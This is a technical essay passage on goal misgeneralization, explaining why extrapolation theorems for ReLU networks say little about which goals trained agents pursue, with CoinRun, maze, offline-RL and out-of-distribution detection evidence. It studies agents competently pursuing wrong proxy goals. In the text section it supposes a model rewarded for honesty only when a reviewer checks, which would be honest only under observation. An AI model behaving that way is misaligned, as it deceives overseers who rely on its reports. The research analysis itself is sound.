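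Ordinary networks do have biases, but similar algebra applies to them. If b stands for all the biases of a ReLU network, then

f(tx; b) = t · f(x; b/t).

As t grows, b/t shrinks towards zero. The network therefore chooses the same action far along the ray through x as it would at x with its biases set to zero, unless removing the biases leaves the top scores tied. This holds with convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but not with normalisation layers. So whether a maze agent stays competent far out depends on whether it can still solve mazes without its biases. One could test that on ordinary frames, but the theorems don't predict the result.

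Dimming a frame instead moves it along the ray toward the origin. As t shrinks, b/t grows until the biases outweigh the image, every frame gets nearly the same scores, and competence disappears. This is consistent with ordinary networks losing accuracy at low contrast.

Real cameras and screens complicate the example because brightening eventually clips the pixel values, which distorts the colours and takes the frame off the ray. A simpler case is an agent on a plane whose only input is its position (x, y) relative to a base. Let its scores for moving west, east, south and north be x, −x, y and −y. At every point t(3, 1) with t > 0, the top action is west, so the action is fixed along the ray, as the derivation requires. The agent never responds to its distance from the base, but its goal doesn't require it to. From any distance, it returns by going west until x and y are equal, then alternating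 between south and west.

Now suppose that training had instead left the agent with a base five steps too far east, so that its scores for west and east are x − 5 and 5 − x. This changes the constants but not the slopes. Far along almost any ray, the constants don't affect the choice, so the two agents make the same moves there and differ only close to the base. In this example, the far-field policy is competent, but it doesn't show which of the two goals the agent has.

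Langosco and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a value estimate predicted. The NTK theorems and the bound of Kang and colleagues assume other losses, so the training also differs. This difference doesn't affect the fixed-action result, which needs only a finite ReLU network.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies how policy gradient extrapolates in the Linear Quadratic Regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. It proves that how well a controller extrapolates to new starting states depends on how much exploration the system induces from the starting states in training. So in the one setting here where the theory covers policy gradient, extrapolation depends on where the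 system went during training, and distance from the training inputs is not enough to predict it.

### Optimising against a learned value

The theorems are more relevant when something maximises the network's output. In Q-learning, a network takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Because the action is part of the input, choosing an action means searching through raw input space. The search tends to pick unfamiliar actions that the network overestimates. If the output rises linearly beyond the data, the search goes as far in that direction as it can.

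Overestimation does the most damage in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an agent that could act would try the overestimated action, get a worse result than it expected and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way. Its training also carries the error into other estimates, because the target for Q(s, a) is the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

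Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, used the neural tangent kernel to work out when this feedback runs away. Let X be the state–action pairs in the data, X\* the next states paired with the actions that the agent would choose there, and u the list of gaps between estimates and targets. If the chosen actions are stable and the learning rate η is very small, each update gives

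u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X).

Here G is the table of kernel similarities between two sets of inputs. Training diverges if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. For a single transition from x to x\*, this happens if γG(x\*, x) is greater than G(x, x). Raising the estimate at x then raises the target by more, so the gap widens and the next update is larger.

In ReLU networks, the similarity between two inputs can rise with distance. Yue and colleagues measured it in a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and found that a change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). They attribute this mainly to the network becoming linear for inputs of large norm. If x\* were (4, 4) and γ were 0.99, each rise of 1 in the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) would raise its target by about 4.5. In their experiments, the agent's chosen actions always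 moved to the border of the allowed set, where the norm is largest.

According to the theory, when a two-layer network is trained by plain gradient descent, the reciprocal of the gap should fall linearly and reach zero at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of a run and predicted a crash at step 605, the step at which the network's outputs became NaN (not a number).

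Yue and colleagues' analysis applies to networks of finite width, provided that the kernel's direction and the chosen actions stop changing after some point in training. They observed this in all their environments with ordinary finite networks. This partly answers the silence view's objection that kernel formulas exclude feature learning, since the analysis uses the kernel the network has after its features have changed. But Yue and colleagues can't explain why the kernel's direction stops changing. They also leave out the slowly updated copy of the network that most practical algorithms use to compute targets, and their analysis doesn't extend to online learning, where new data disturbs the kernel.

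Their remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size. This made the similarity fall with distance. With the datasets for nine simulated walking and running tasks cut to 1% of their size, layer normalisation raised the total scores of two standard algorithms, CQL from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC from 70 to 228.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that this solves only part of the problem. It describes an experiment that trained Q-networks only on the recorded state–action pairs, to rule out the feedback loop, and then found the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The table gives the average size of the recorded and highest-valued actions in four datasets, as a fraction of the largest possible size.

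| Actions | hopper-medium | pen-cloned | antmaze-umaze-diverse | antmaze-ultra-diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Highest-valued | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highest-valued, with layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

So the pull towards extreme actions can arise without Yue and colleagues' loop, and layer normalisation hardly weakens it. Normalisation bounds the estimates outside the data, but an optimiser still goes to the edge of the allowed range if the estimates are slightly higher there than elsewhere. The paper's solution makes the estimates decline outside the data. It trains the network to give very low values to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range. It also combines normalisation with much larger rewards, which force the network to make finer distinctions and so reduce the kernel similarity between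 recorded and unrecorded actions.

These extreme actions are all legal. A robot, for example, can apply full torque to every joint at once. This makes the evidence more relevant than results from scaled-up noise images.

Other work uses the kernel to control the search directly. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state a bound for the NTK regime. If an action ã lies within ε of a recorded action a, the estimates for the two differ by at most

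C(√n · √ε + 2ε),

where C is a finite constant and n is the smaller of the norms of the two state–action inputs. Their algorithm therefore searches only near recorded actions, and allows a wider search around poor actions than around good ones. For small ε the first term dominates, so making the neighbourhood 100 times smaller tightens the bound only about tenfold. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) puts the kernel to the opposite use. It derives a closed-form solution for how an infinitely wide ReLU network's value estimates evolve, and uses it to search all states and actions for promising ones to explore.

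In this setting, a theorem about raw inputs does help to predict what an agent will pursue, but whether that counts as a goal is less clear. A walking robot that applies full torque to every joint will probably fall over, which is a failure of capability by the definition of Langosco and colleagues. The agent's behavior looks more like pursuit of a goal when its competence comes from a separate component. For example, a planner might have an accurate model of a building's heating and a reward network trained on temperatures from 15 to 20 °C, a range in which people preferred warmer rooms. People's real preference peaks at 22 °C, but the network's predicted reward keeps rising in a straight line. If the planner can reach 40 °C, it will get there efficiently and stay. It is competently pursuing a wrong goal, "as hot as possible", which someone who knew the theorem and the slope at 20 °C could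 have predicted.

The prediction depends on temperature being an input coordinate. If the reward network took camera images of the room as input, "hotter" would correspond to no simple direction in its inputs. Drift to a constant wouldn't offer much protection either, because it is only an average tendency across unfamiliar inputs, and an optimiser picks the inputs with the highest outputs. Adversarial images, which are also found by search, were among the exceptions to the drift.

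### The actor and the critic

The maze and CoinRun agents each have a policy network, called the actor, and a value network, called the critic. The critic estimates future reward, and PPO uses its estimates to decide which of the actor's moves to reinforce. If the critic had learned an objective and the actor had learned to pursue it, a theorem about either network would describe the same goal. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the two networks had learned different goals.

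They first compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the value highlighted the wall at the end at least as much as the coin. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, so an actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

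The actor's proxy goal is therefore "move right" and the critic's is "get to the wall", while the designers intended "get the coin". The actor and critic take the same φ(x) as input, so a difference in perception doesn't explain why their goals differ. In training the wall was solid and moving right always ended at it, so the data didn't favour either proxy over the other.

This makes it unclear whether a theorem about "the" objective should apply to the actor or the critic. The critic better matches the theorems' assumptions because it outputs one number and learns by regression, although its targets move as the policy changes. But the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training. Even an exact prediction of its output at the permeable wall would have wrongly suggested that the agent would stay there. The actor's scores determine the behaviour, but the actor learns by policy gradient,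 and none of its 15 outputs estimates how good a situation is. A Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-valued action avoids this problem because the same network evaluates and chooses actions.

### Whether there is a scalar objective at all

Some alignment researchers model a trained agent as having learned one of the reward functions for which its training behaviour is optimal. Opponents of this model object that the set is too large to be informative. For example, one function in the set rewards reaching the end of the level when the coin is there and standing still when it isn't. It fits CoinRun training perfectly, but no agent in the experiments behaved as that function would reward. The opponents expect a trained policy to be a mixture of habits that different contexts activate, with no single quantity that it maximises. They cite the split between actor and critic as evidence.

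Defenders reply that a reward function can describe an agent that doesn't store one. The agent's choices only have to be consistent with the function, and the critic's output has no special authority just because engineers call it a value. This seems right, and Langosco and colleagues take a similar approach: they infer objectives from behaviour and grant that other objectives might fit. But some reward function will fit almost any behaviour in hindsight, so the description is useful only if it predicts what the agent does in new situations. When the wall became permeable, "move right" predicted the agent's behaviour better than "get to the wall" did.

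If a network does contain a scalar objective, that objective is an internal quantity that depends on φ(x) and wasn't trained on its own labels, so theorems about regression on raw inputs don't cover it. If the objective is only a summary of behaviour, the theorems can constrain it through the actor's scores, but the agent with the misplaced base shows that this may do little to determine the goal. That agent made the same far-field moves as the correct agent, and their goals differed in constants that the limit discards.

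## Why a change of meaning need not be a departure in coordinates

The far-field results concern inputs that have moved a long way in raw input space. They would bear directly on goals if a change of meaning always came with such a move, but a small move can change the meaning and a large one can preserve it. A CoinRun frame, like a maze frame, is a list of 12,288 numbers between 0 and 255. Adding 30 to every number gives a slightly brighter picture of the same scene, at a Euclidean distance of 30 × √12,288, or about 3,300, from the original. If the brightness stays fixed and a coin covering 4 × 4 pixels moves, two patches of that size change, or 96 numbers. If each of them changes by 100, the distance is 100 × √96, or about 980. The brightening doesn't change the task, yet it moves the frame more than three times as far as moving the coin, which is the change that exposes a wrong goal.

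Shah and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its observations vertically, which rearranges the input but leaves the task unchanged, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before, but it followed its partner and repeatedly incurred penalties. This change did appear in one part of the raw input, the agent's past rewards, but the agent didn't change its behaviour in response.

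### CoinRun and the 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When the test put it at a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

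An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, which might suggest a slight attraction to it. But *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that its own standard agent's small edge may have come only from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

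Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, made of the same walls, enemies and colours as the rest. These levels add two missing combinations, a coin away from the end of the level and an end without a coin, which distinguish "get the coin" from "move right".

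Further training without rewards can also help. The agent in *CoinRun* trained with the coin at the end, then continued to learn in the test levels without any reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. So the frames seem to contain enough evidence that the coin is no longer at the end, if the training method uses it.

### Support and hull

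"Outside the training data" can mean that an input lies outside the support of the training distribution, that it lies outside the convex hull of the training examples, or that a detector (a program that scores inputs for unfamiliarity) gives it a score above the alarm threshold. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

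The definition based on support correctly counts the moved coin as a shift. The training generator never puts a coin in the middle of a level, so a frame that shows one lies outside the support. Randomising 2% of the levels makes every test level possible in training, so by this definition the shift disappears. But it would also disappear if only one level in a million were randomised, whereas the agents improved as the share grew. We can apply the definition here only because the generator is a known program, and no one can list the photographs that a photo collection might have contained.

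Neither the hull nor the support contains the other. The average of two training frames lies inside the hull, but it is a double exposure with two half-transparent characters, which the generator never produces. A new level from the training generator lies inside the support by definition, but its frames almost certainly lie outside the hull of the frames the agent saw.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 12,288, that threshold is more than 10^1,845 points.

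Game frames are far from uniform and may lie on a simple low-dimensional surface. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that such a surface doesn't make the hull easier to fill if it curves through many dimensions. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, even if the data lie on a one-dimensional curve.

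They also tested whether a learned representation solves the problem. They mapped each image to 512 numbers in three ways, picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. The table gives the percentages for ImageNet, with about a million training images and 100,000 test images.

| Mapping to 512 numbers | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
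|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of the pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Training the network did not bring test images into the hull. The share of test images inside the hull cannot be above 1% in all 512 dimensions either, because a point inside a hull stays inside when we drop coordinates. Since image classifiers still perform well on test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is normal and does not indicate how well a model generalises.

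*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) studied a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 whose last hidden layer has 64 features. Every test image also lay outside the hull of the training images in this smaller space, but most lay close to it and far from the boundaries between classes. Ambiguous images tended to lie farther from the hull and closer to the boundaries. Adversarial attacks, however, moved images towards the hull, so an image can get nearer to the training data by this measure while an attack makes the network misclassify it.

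In *Over-parameterization* (2022), Yousefzadeh reports that two images can be close in pixels and far apart in the 64 features, or the reverse. Yousefzadeh also proves that if a polynomial classifier has a high enough degree, infinitely many others match it as closely as we like inside the hull and differ from it outside. Low training error therefore doesn't determine how a classifier behaves outside the hull. This resembles the problem of proxy goals, but it applies equally to an ordinary test image and to an image in which the coin has moved, since both lie outside the hull.

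Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that Balestriero and colleagues looked for the hull in the wrong space. Suppose two neurons each respond most strongly to a different value of one quantity, such as an angle. Testing on an angle halfway between two training angles is interpolation. But as the angle changes, the pair of activations traces a curve that leaves the straight line between the two training points, so the test point is outside the hull in activations even though its angle is between the training angles.

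To recover the underlying quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them, on the last 128 hidden units of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted mistakes, and knowing whether an image lay inside the hull added little predictive value that was consistent across networks and datasets.

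Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create false interpolation. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions by eight standard methods. In the resulting pictures, many corners wrongly appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is harder to dismiss because it preserves the classifier's accuracy, but the result still depends on how many dimensions we keep.

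Hull membership in raw pixels or full activations can't predict whether a network will be right, because nearly all inputs fall outside the hull and the network classifies most of them correctly. It can't reveal a change of meaning either. Distance to the training examples in a learned representation predicts ordinary classification errors better, but it could detect a moved coin only if the representation responded to the coin.

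### Detectors and the moved coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then let it ask an expert for the next move in levels where the coin was placed at random. In one set of methods, the agent asked when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain compared with its training runs. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

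Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, once on raw frames and once on activations from the agent's penultimate layer. The pixel version barely improved on the uncertainty methods, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels compared with backgrounds and monsters. The activation version did better, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of a misplaced coin. Neither version beat asking at random moments.

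Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which would be impossible in real deployment, to find out what information was available. The helper that received raw frames asked for the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. They conclude that the agent's activations do not capture the coin at all.

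So the change was present in the pixels, though too small for the detector to pick up, and apparently missing from the late activations. This fits poorly with the silence view, in which the relevant shift occurs in the learned representation. However, the evidence comes from one game and one late layer, and earlier layers may still represent the coin.

Image detectors meant to flag new classes often respond more to a change of style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that are absent from the standard ImageNet training set but resemble it in style. They compared these with sketches of the familiar classes. All nine detectors they tested usually rated a sketch as less familiar than a photograph of a new class. One, based on distance to the nearest training images in feature space, did so about 74% of the time.

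Zooming in on a correctly classified photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. Three newer detectors had rated the original as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class photographs, but after the zoom those figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%. Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training, because the detectors still rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar when they ran on networks with random weights.

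Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such errors are built into the approach. Some detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty and others measure distance in its features, but neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a blurry photograph of a familiar animal. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

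### The coverage condition on images

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues requires a connected set of possible training inputs that covers every direction, but images cover only a tiny fraction of directions. Raw pixel values are never negative, so all frames of 12,288 numbers lie in the same one of the 2^12,288 regions defined by the signs of the coordinates. Xu and colleagues found large errors when they restricted some coordinates of the training inputs to one sign.

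Engineers often subtract an average from each pixel so that the values take both signs, but the images still leave most directions uncovered. A random direction looks like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs and game frames tend to be similar. In handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in almost every image, much like the fixed coordinate that also caused large errors in the experiments. Strictly, digital images can't satisfy the condition, because there are only finitely many possible images and a finite set of more than one point isn't connected.

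The guarantee therefore doesn't apply even before any shift occurs, whether every coin in CoinRun training is at the end or 2% or 100% of the coins are placed at random. Agents trained in these ways behave very differently, so the condition, applied to pixels, can't be used to tell an agent that will seek the coin from one that won't. The condition is sufficient, so failing it doesn't prove that a network will extrapolate badly. Xu and colleagues compare it to the requirement for linear regression to identify a unique answer, which is only that the training inputs span all dimensions. A ReLU network needs more because it can represent many more functions.

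### Camels and deserts

Xu and colleagues nevertheless use the condition to explain why a network that has seen camels only in deserts may go wrong. This explanation can't hold for pixel inputs, because the condition would still fail after we added photographs of camels on grass to the training set.

The argument does work if "camel" and "desert" are themselves the coordinates. Suppose a network receives two numbers, z₁ = 1 for a camel or −1 for a cow, and z₂ = 1 for desert or −1 for grass, and the correct output is z₁. Training contains only camels in deserts, (1, 1), and cows on grass, (−1, −1). For a two-layer ReLU network without biases in the NTK regime, the similarity to an example minus the similarity to its opposite is proportional to an ordinary inner product, and the kernel formula reduces to

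f(z) = (z₁ + z₂)/2.

This function is right on both training examples and gives 0 for a camel on grass, (1, −1). If we add a camel on grass and a cow in a desert, the training set consists of two perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Those are the examples that Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues requires, so the network learns f(z) = z₁ exactly.

The sizes of the features matter too. Suppose the background number is three times as large, perhaps because sand fills more of the picture, so that the training examples are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The formula becomes (z₁ + 3z₂)/10, and a camel on grass, now (1, −3), scores −0.8, so the network classes it as a cow.

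If we read z₁ as the coin and z₂ as the end wall, this resembles CoinRun. The randomised levels supply the missing combinations, and without them the larger feature dominates. But the agent received pixels, and training need not have turned them into two such numbers. When the coin and the end always occur together, the reward does not favour representing them separately, and Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that the network didn't represent the coin. Xu and colleagues' argument is best read as conditional on the earlier layers having already separated the features whose combinations are missing.

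### Text

For language models, it isn't even settled what distance means. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's raw input is a learned vector, or embedding, for each token. Multiplying one of these vectors by ten generally gives a vector that belongs to no token, so no typed prompt can move along a ray. Researchers can feed such vectors to a model directly, but then the input no longer corresponds to any text. Text inputs also can't form the connected set in Theorem 2, because a finite vocabulary gives only separate points.

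The other definitions don't transfer well. If we check a prompt token by token, almost nothing in it counts as new, because practically every token occurred in training. If we check whole sequences, nearly every prompt of moderate length is new, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. The support is also unclear, because it depends on whether we count every string that might have appeared or only the kinds of text that people write.

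The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing "not" to "now" in "The tests must not run on the live server" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and ask for the same thing. The individual coordinates of an embedding don't provide a better measure, because they have no fixed meaning.

Another option is to count text as outside the distribution when the model assigns it a low probability. This is easy to compute but nearly circular, because text then counts as unfamiliar whenever it is unfamiliar to the model. It can also miss the shifts that matter for goals. Suppose training rewarded a model for admitting its mistakes, always in settings where a reviewer would check the work. The goals "be honest" and "be honest when someone will check" would have earned the same reward. A prompt mentioning that the reviewer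 is on holiday would separate the two goals, even if its words were as probable as any others.

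## Restating the theorems for the learned representation

Moving a coin barely changes an input's pixel coordinates, so the restatement view is that the theorems should be stated in better coordinates. A learned representation is hard to inspect, so it helps to begin with one that a person chose, because we know exactly where it places every new input.

### A feature map chosen by hand

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network of tanh units to compute sin(x) from examples between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. When the network received x itself, its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size inside the training range and 155.9% outside. When they gave an identical network the pair φ(x) = (sin x, cos x) instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both ranges.

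The second network had an easier test because extrapolation in x became interpolation in φ. As x runs from −π to π, the pair (sin x, cos x) goes once around a circle, and as x continues to 3π, it goes around the same circle again. Every test point therefore lands on a point that the training range already covered.

This choice of φ assumes that the target repeats. One degree-9 polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine on the training range but diverges from it outside that range. If that polynomial had been the true target, the network with circular features would have been wrong by 99.8% on the test range.

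Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well data from the training range can settle such a choice. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by at most ε (root mean square) over the training inputs, and that we have n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Their Proposition 1 concerns any procedure that uses these observations to decide which function produced them. For at least one of the two functions, the procedure is right with probability at most

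P(√n · ε / 2σ),

where P(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 100 observations, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this is about 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it is above 99%, so the limit matters only when noise hides the difference. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that it is vacuous for their sine experiment, which had no noise. Even so, cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out parts of the training data, chose the circular features over raw and polynomial ones in only 81.3% of 300 trials. Scoring the candidates just beyond the edge of the training data chose the circular features every time.

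In the maze, the two candidate goals agree on every training level, so ε is 0 and the bound is ½, however many levels the agent plays. The proposition is about noisy regression, but exact agreement doesn't need that assumption, because data with the same distribution under both goals can't favour either. A little data from outside the zone of agreement is much more informative. With the same noise as before, ten observations where the two functions differ by 0.5 are enough to identify the right one more than 99.99% of the time. This may be part of why randomising the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped so much.

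The right feature map is not enough, however. The table gives the percentage error outside the training range for four targets. Inside that range, the networks with raw inputs had errors of at most 6.9%.

| Target | Network, raw inputs | Network, transformed inputs | Linear fit, transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 155.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| x², with noise | 85.1 | 83.3 | 3.2 |
| Orbital periods of exoplanets | 79.0 | 60.9 | 3.8 |
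| Rates in a simulated chemical reaction | 24.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |

For x², the transformation takes the logarithm of both input and output, which turns the curve into the straight line log y = 2 log x. Training inputs from 1 to 2 become values from 0 to 0.69, and test inputs from 2 to 10 become values from 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to extrapolate in the new coordinates. A linear fit continues the line by construction, while the network does not.

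Aguilar and colleagues conclude that extrapolation needs a suitable map to new coordinates, a class of models that can express the target in those coordinates, and enough training data in them. For a periodic target with d inputs, enough data meant roughly 4^d examples, or 256 for four inputs and more than a trillion for twenty.

A partly correct map can be worse than none. When Aguilar and colleagues applied the exact map to only some of four interacting inputs, the error outside the training range was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs. In another test, they applied the map to every input but set its frequency 10% too low, and the error outside the range was about 30 times that of the exact map, although the error inside was slightly smaller. A learned φ is unlikely to be exactly right, so a good fit in training is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

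The approach also works on images when someone knows which variation to remove. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. On slides from a fourth hospital, which used a different stain colour, it scored 0.754 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Converting every image to a common stain colour raised the score to 0.984. In the maze, a map that discards colour would similarly leave the agent with only shape. But choosing that map would amount to choosing the goal, because it means deciding in advance that colour is irrelevant.

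### A head on a frozen representation

Xu and colleagues proposed the same kind of repair alongside their theorems, splitting a difficult target into a feature map and a simpler function of the features that a network can extrapolate. For example, they trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity, and supplied the mass-weighted, inverse-square pull between each pair of objects as an input. This input added no information, but it left the network only linear functions to learn, and the network extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances.

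To apply the idea to a learned representation, write the network as

f(x) = h(φ(x)),

where φ stands for the layers that compute the representation and h, the head, for the layers that read it. Suppose that φ is frozen, so training changes only h, and that the head is a single linear layer, h(z) = w·z. Start from w = 0 and train on n examples by gradient descent on squared error. Each update adds a multiple of some φ(xᵢ) to w, so w is always a weighted sum of the training activations, w = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ). Let K be the table of inner products Kᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). If K has an inverse, fitting every training target requires Kα = y, and therefore

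f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), where α = K⁻¹y.

This is the kernel regression formula with φ(x)·φ(x′) as the similarity function. The resulting w is also the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Any other vector that fits equals w plus a component perpendicular to all the training activations, which makes it longer without changing any training output.

Suppose φ describes an object by four numbers (yellow, line-shaped, red, gem-shaped) and responds twice as strongly to colour as to shape. The training object, a yellow line, is (2, 1, 0, 0) and has a target score of 1. The formula gives w = (2, 1, 0, 0)/5, with no weight on the red and gem features because they never occurred in training. A yellow gem, (2, 0, 0, 1), scores 0.8, and a red line, (0, 1, 2, 0), scores 0.2. If φ responded twice as strongly to shape instead, the scores would swap. Given φ, the formula predicts which object the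 head will favour, and we can compare that prediction with what trained agents do. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the maze preference can change with the random seed, as we would expect if the relative strength of colour and shape in φ varied between runs.

Part of this holds under more realistic training. If a linear head is trained from zero with plain gradient descent, every update is a combination of training activations, whatever the loss, so the head does not respond to directions in φ that never occurred in training. Random starting weights would leave a random response in those directions, unless weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, removed it. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates need not be combinations of the training activations.

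The theorems about straight-line behaviour also carry over. If h is a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime with squared loss, we can treat the pairs (φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) as the dataset. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues then implies that the slope of the head's output approaches a constant far out along any ray in φ-space. The proof does not depend on what the coordinates mean. Hein and colleagues' lemma requires fewer assumptions and applies to every finite ReLU head.

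But real inputs cannot follow a ray in φ-space forever. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255 and φ is continuous, so the activations that legal images can produce are bounded. Every ray eventually leaves this bounded region, and the limit concerns points beyond it. The result matters only if the head becomes nearly linear before the ray leaves the region. Unfamiliar images may not move activations outwards at all. Kang and colleagues found that the part of the activations that later layers read often shrinks for such images.

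### What the restatement needs

The derivation assumes that φ is fixed before the head is trained. This is accurate when engineers freeze an encoder trained on another task and train a new head on it. In the maze agent, however, the same rewards shaped φ and the head together, so the similarity φ(x)·φ(x′) depends on the targets that the formula was supposed to turn into predictions. If we froze the final φ and retrained the head from zero, the formula would describe the new head exactly. But it would describe the original head only if the two heads agreed, which we would have to check.

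In φ-space too, Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues guarantee exact recovery of a linear target only if the training activations vary enough to meet their conditions. If h reads φ after a ReLU, no coordinate of φ is negative, so Theorem 2's condition fails for the same reason it fails for pixels.

A looser condition would require only that the training activations include the missing combinations, such as yellow without a line and a line without yellow. But the maze would then have rewarded one of them and not the other, so the training data would have distinguished the goals. The recovery theorems are therefore most useful when the opportunity for goal misgeneralization is already gone. The minimum-norm formula is more informative about the original maze because it gives an answer when combinations are missing.

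The most serious requirement is knowing where φ sends the new input. In the sine experiment, φ is a formula we can evaluate at any x. A learned φ is itself a trained network, and nothing guarantees how it behaves outside its training data. No training frame contained a red line, so rewards never directly shaped φ's response to one. φ might respond strongly to the line's shape, or hardly at all, or as it does to some red background texture. To predict its response, we would need a theorem about a trained network at an input that looks ordinary at the pixel level but lies outside the training support, which is the original problem. Splitting φ into earlier and later layers only moves the problem closer to the pixels.

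We can use the formula to predict a network's behaviour before its head has been trained. Given a frozen encoder, labelled examples and test images, we can compute the inner products and work out what a linear head trained on those labels will do. Once the head exists, anyone who can run φ on a test frame can also run the whole network, so the formula would only explain an output they already have.

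Aguilar and colleagues provide evidence of a large gap between a chosen map and a learned one. They trained three kinds of sequence model on labels that repeat after a fixed number of positions. When the models received the position as a point on a circle with the right period, their average error on later positions was below 0.22% in every setting. The other position encodings had errors between about 5.5% and 99%, compared with 99.6% for guessing. These included encodings with trainable frequencies, which could represent the right period but did not reliably learn it.

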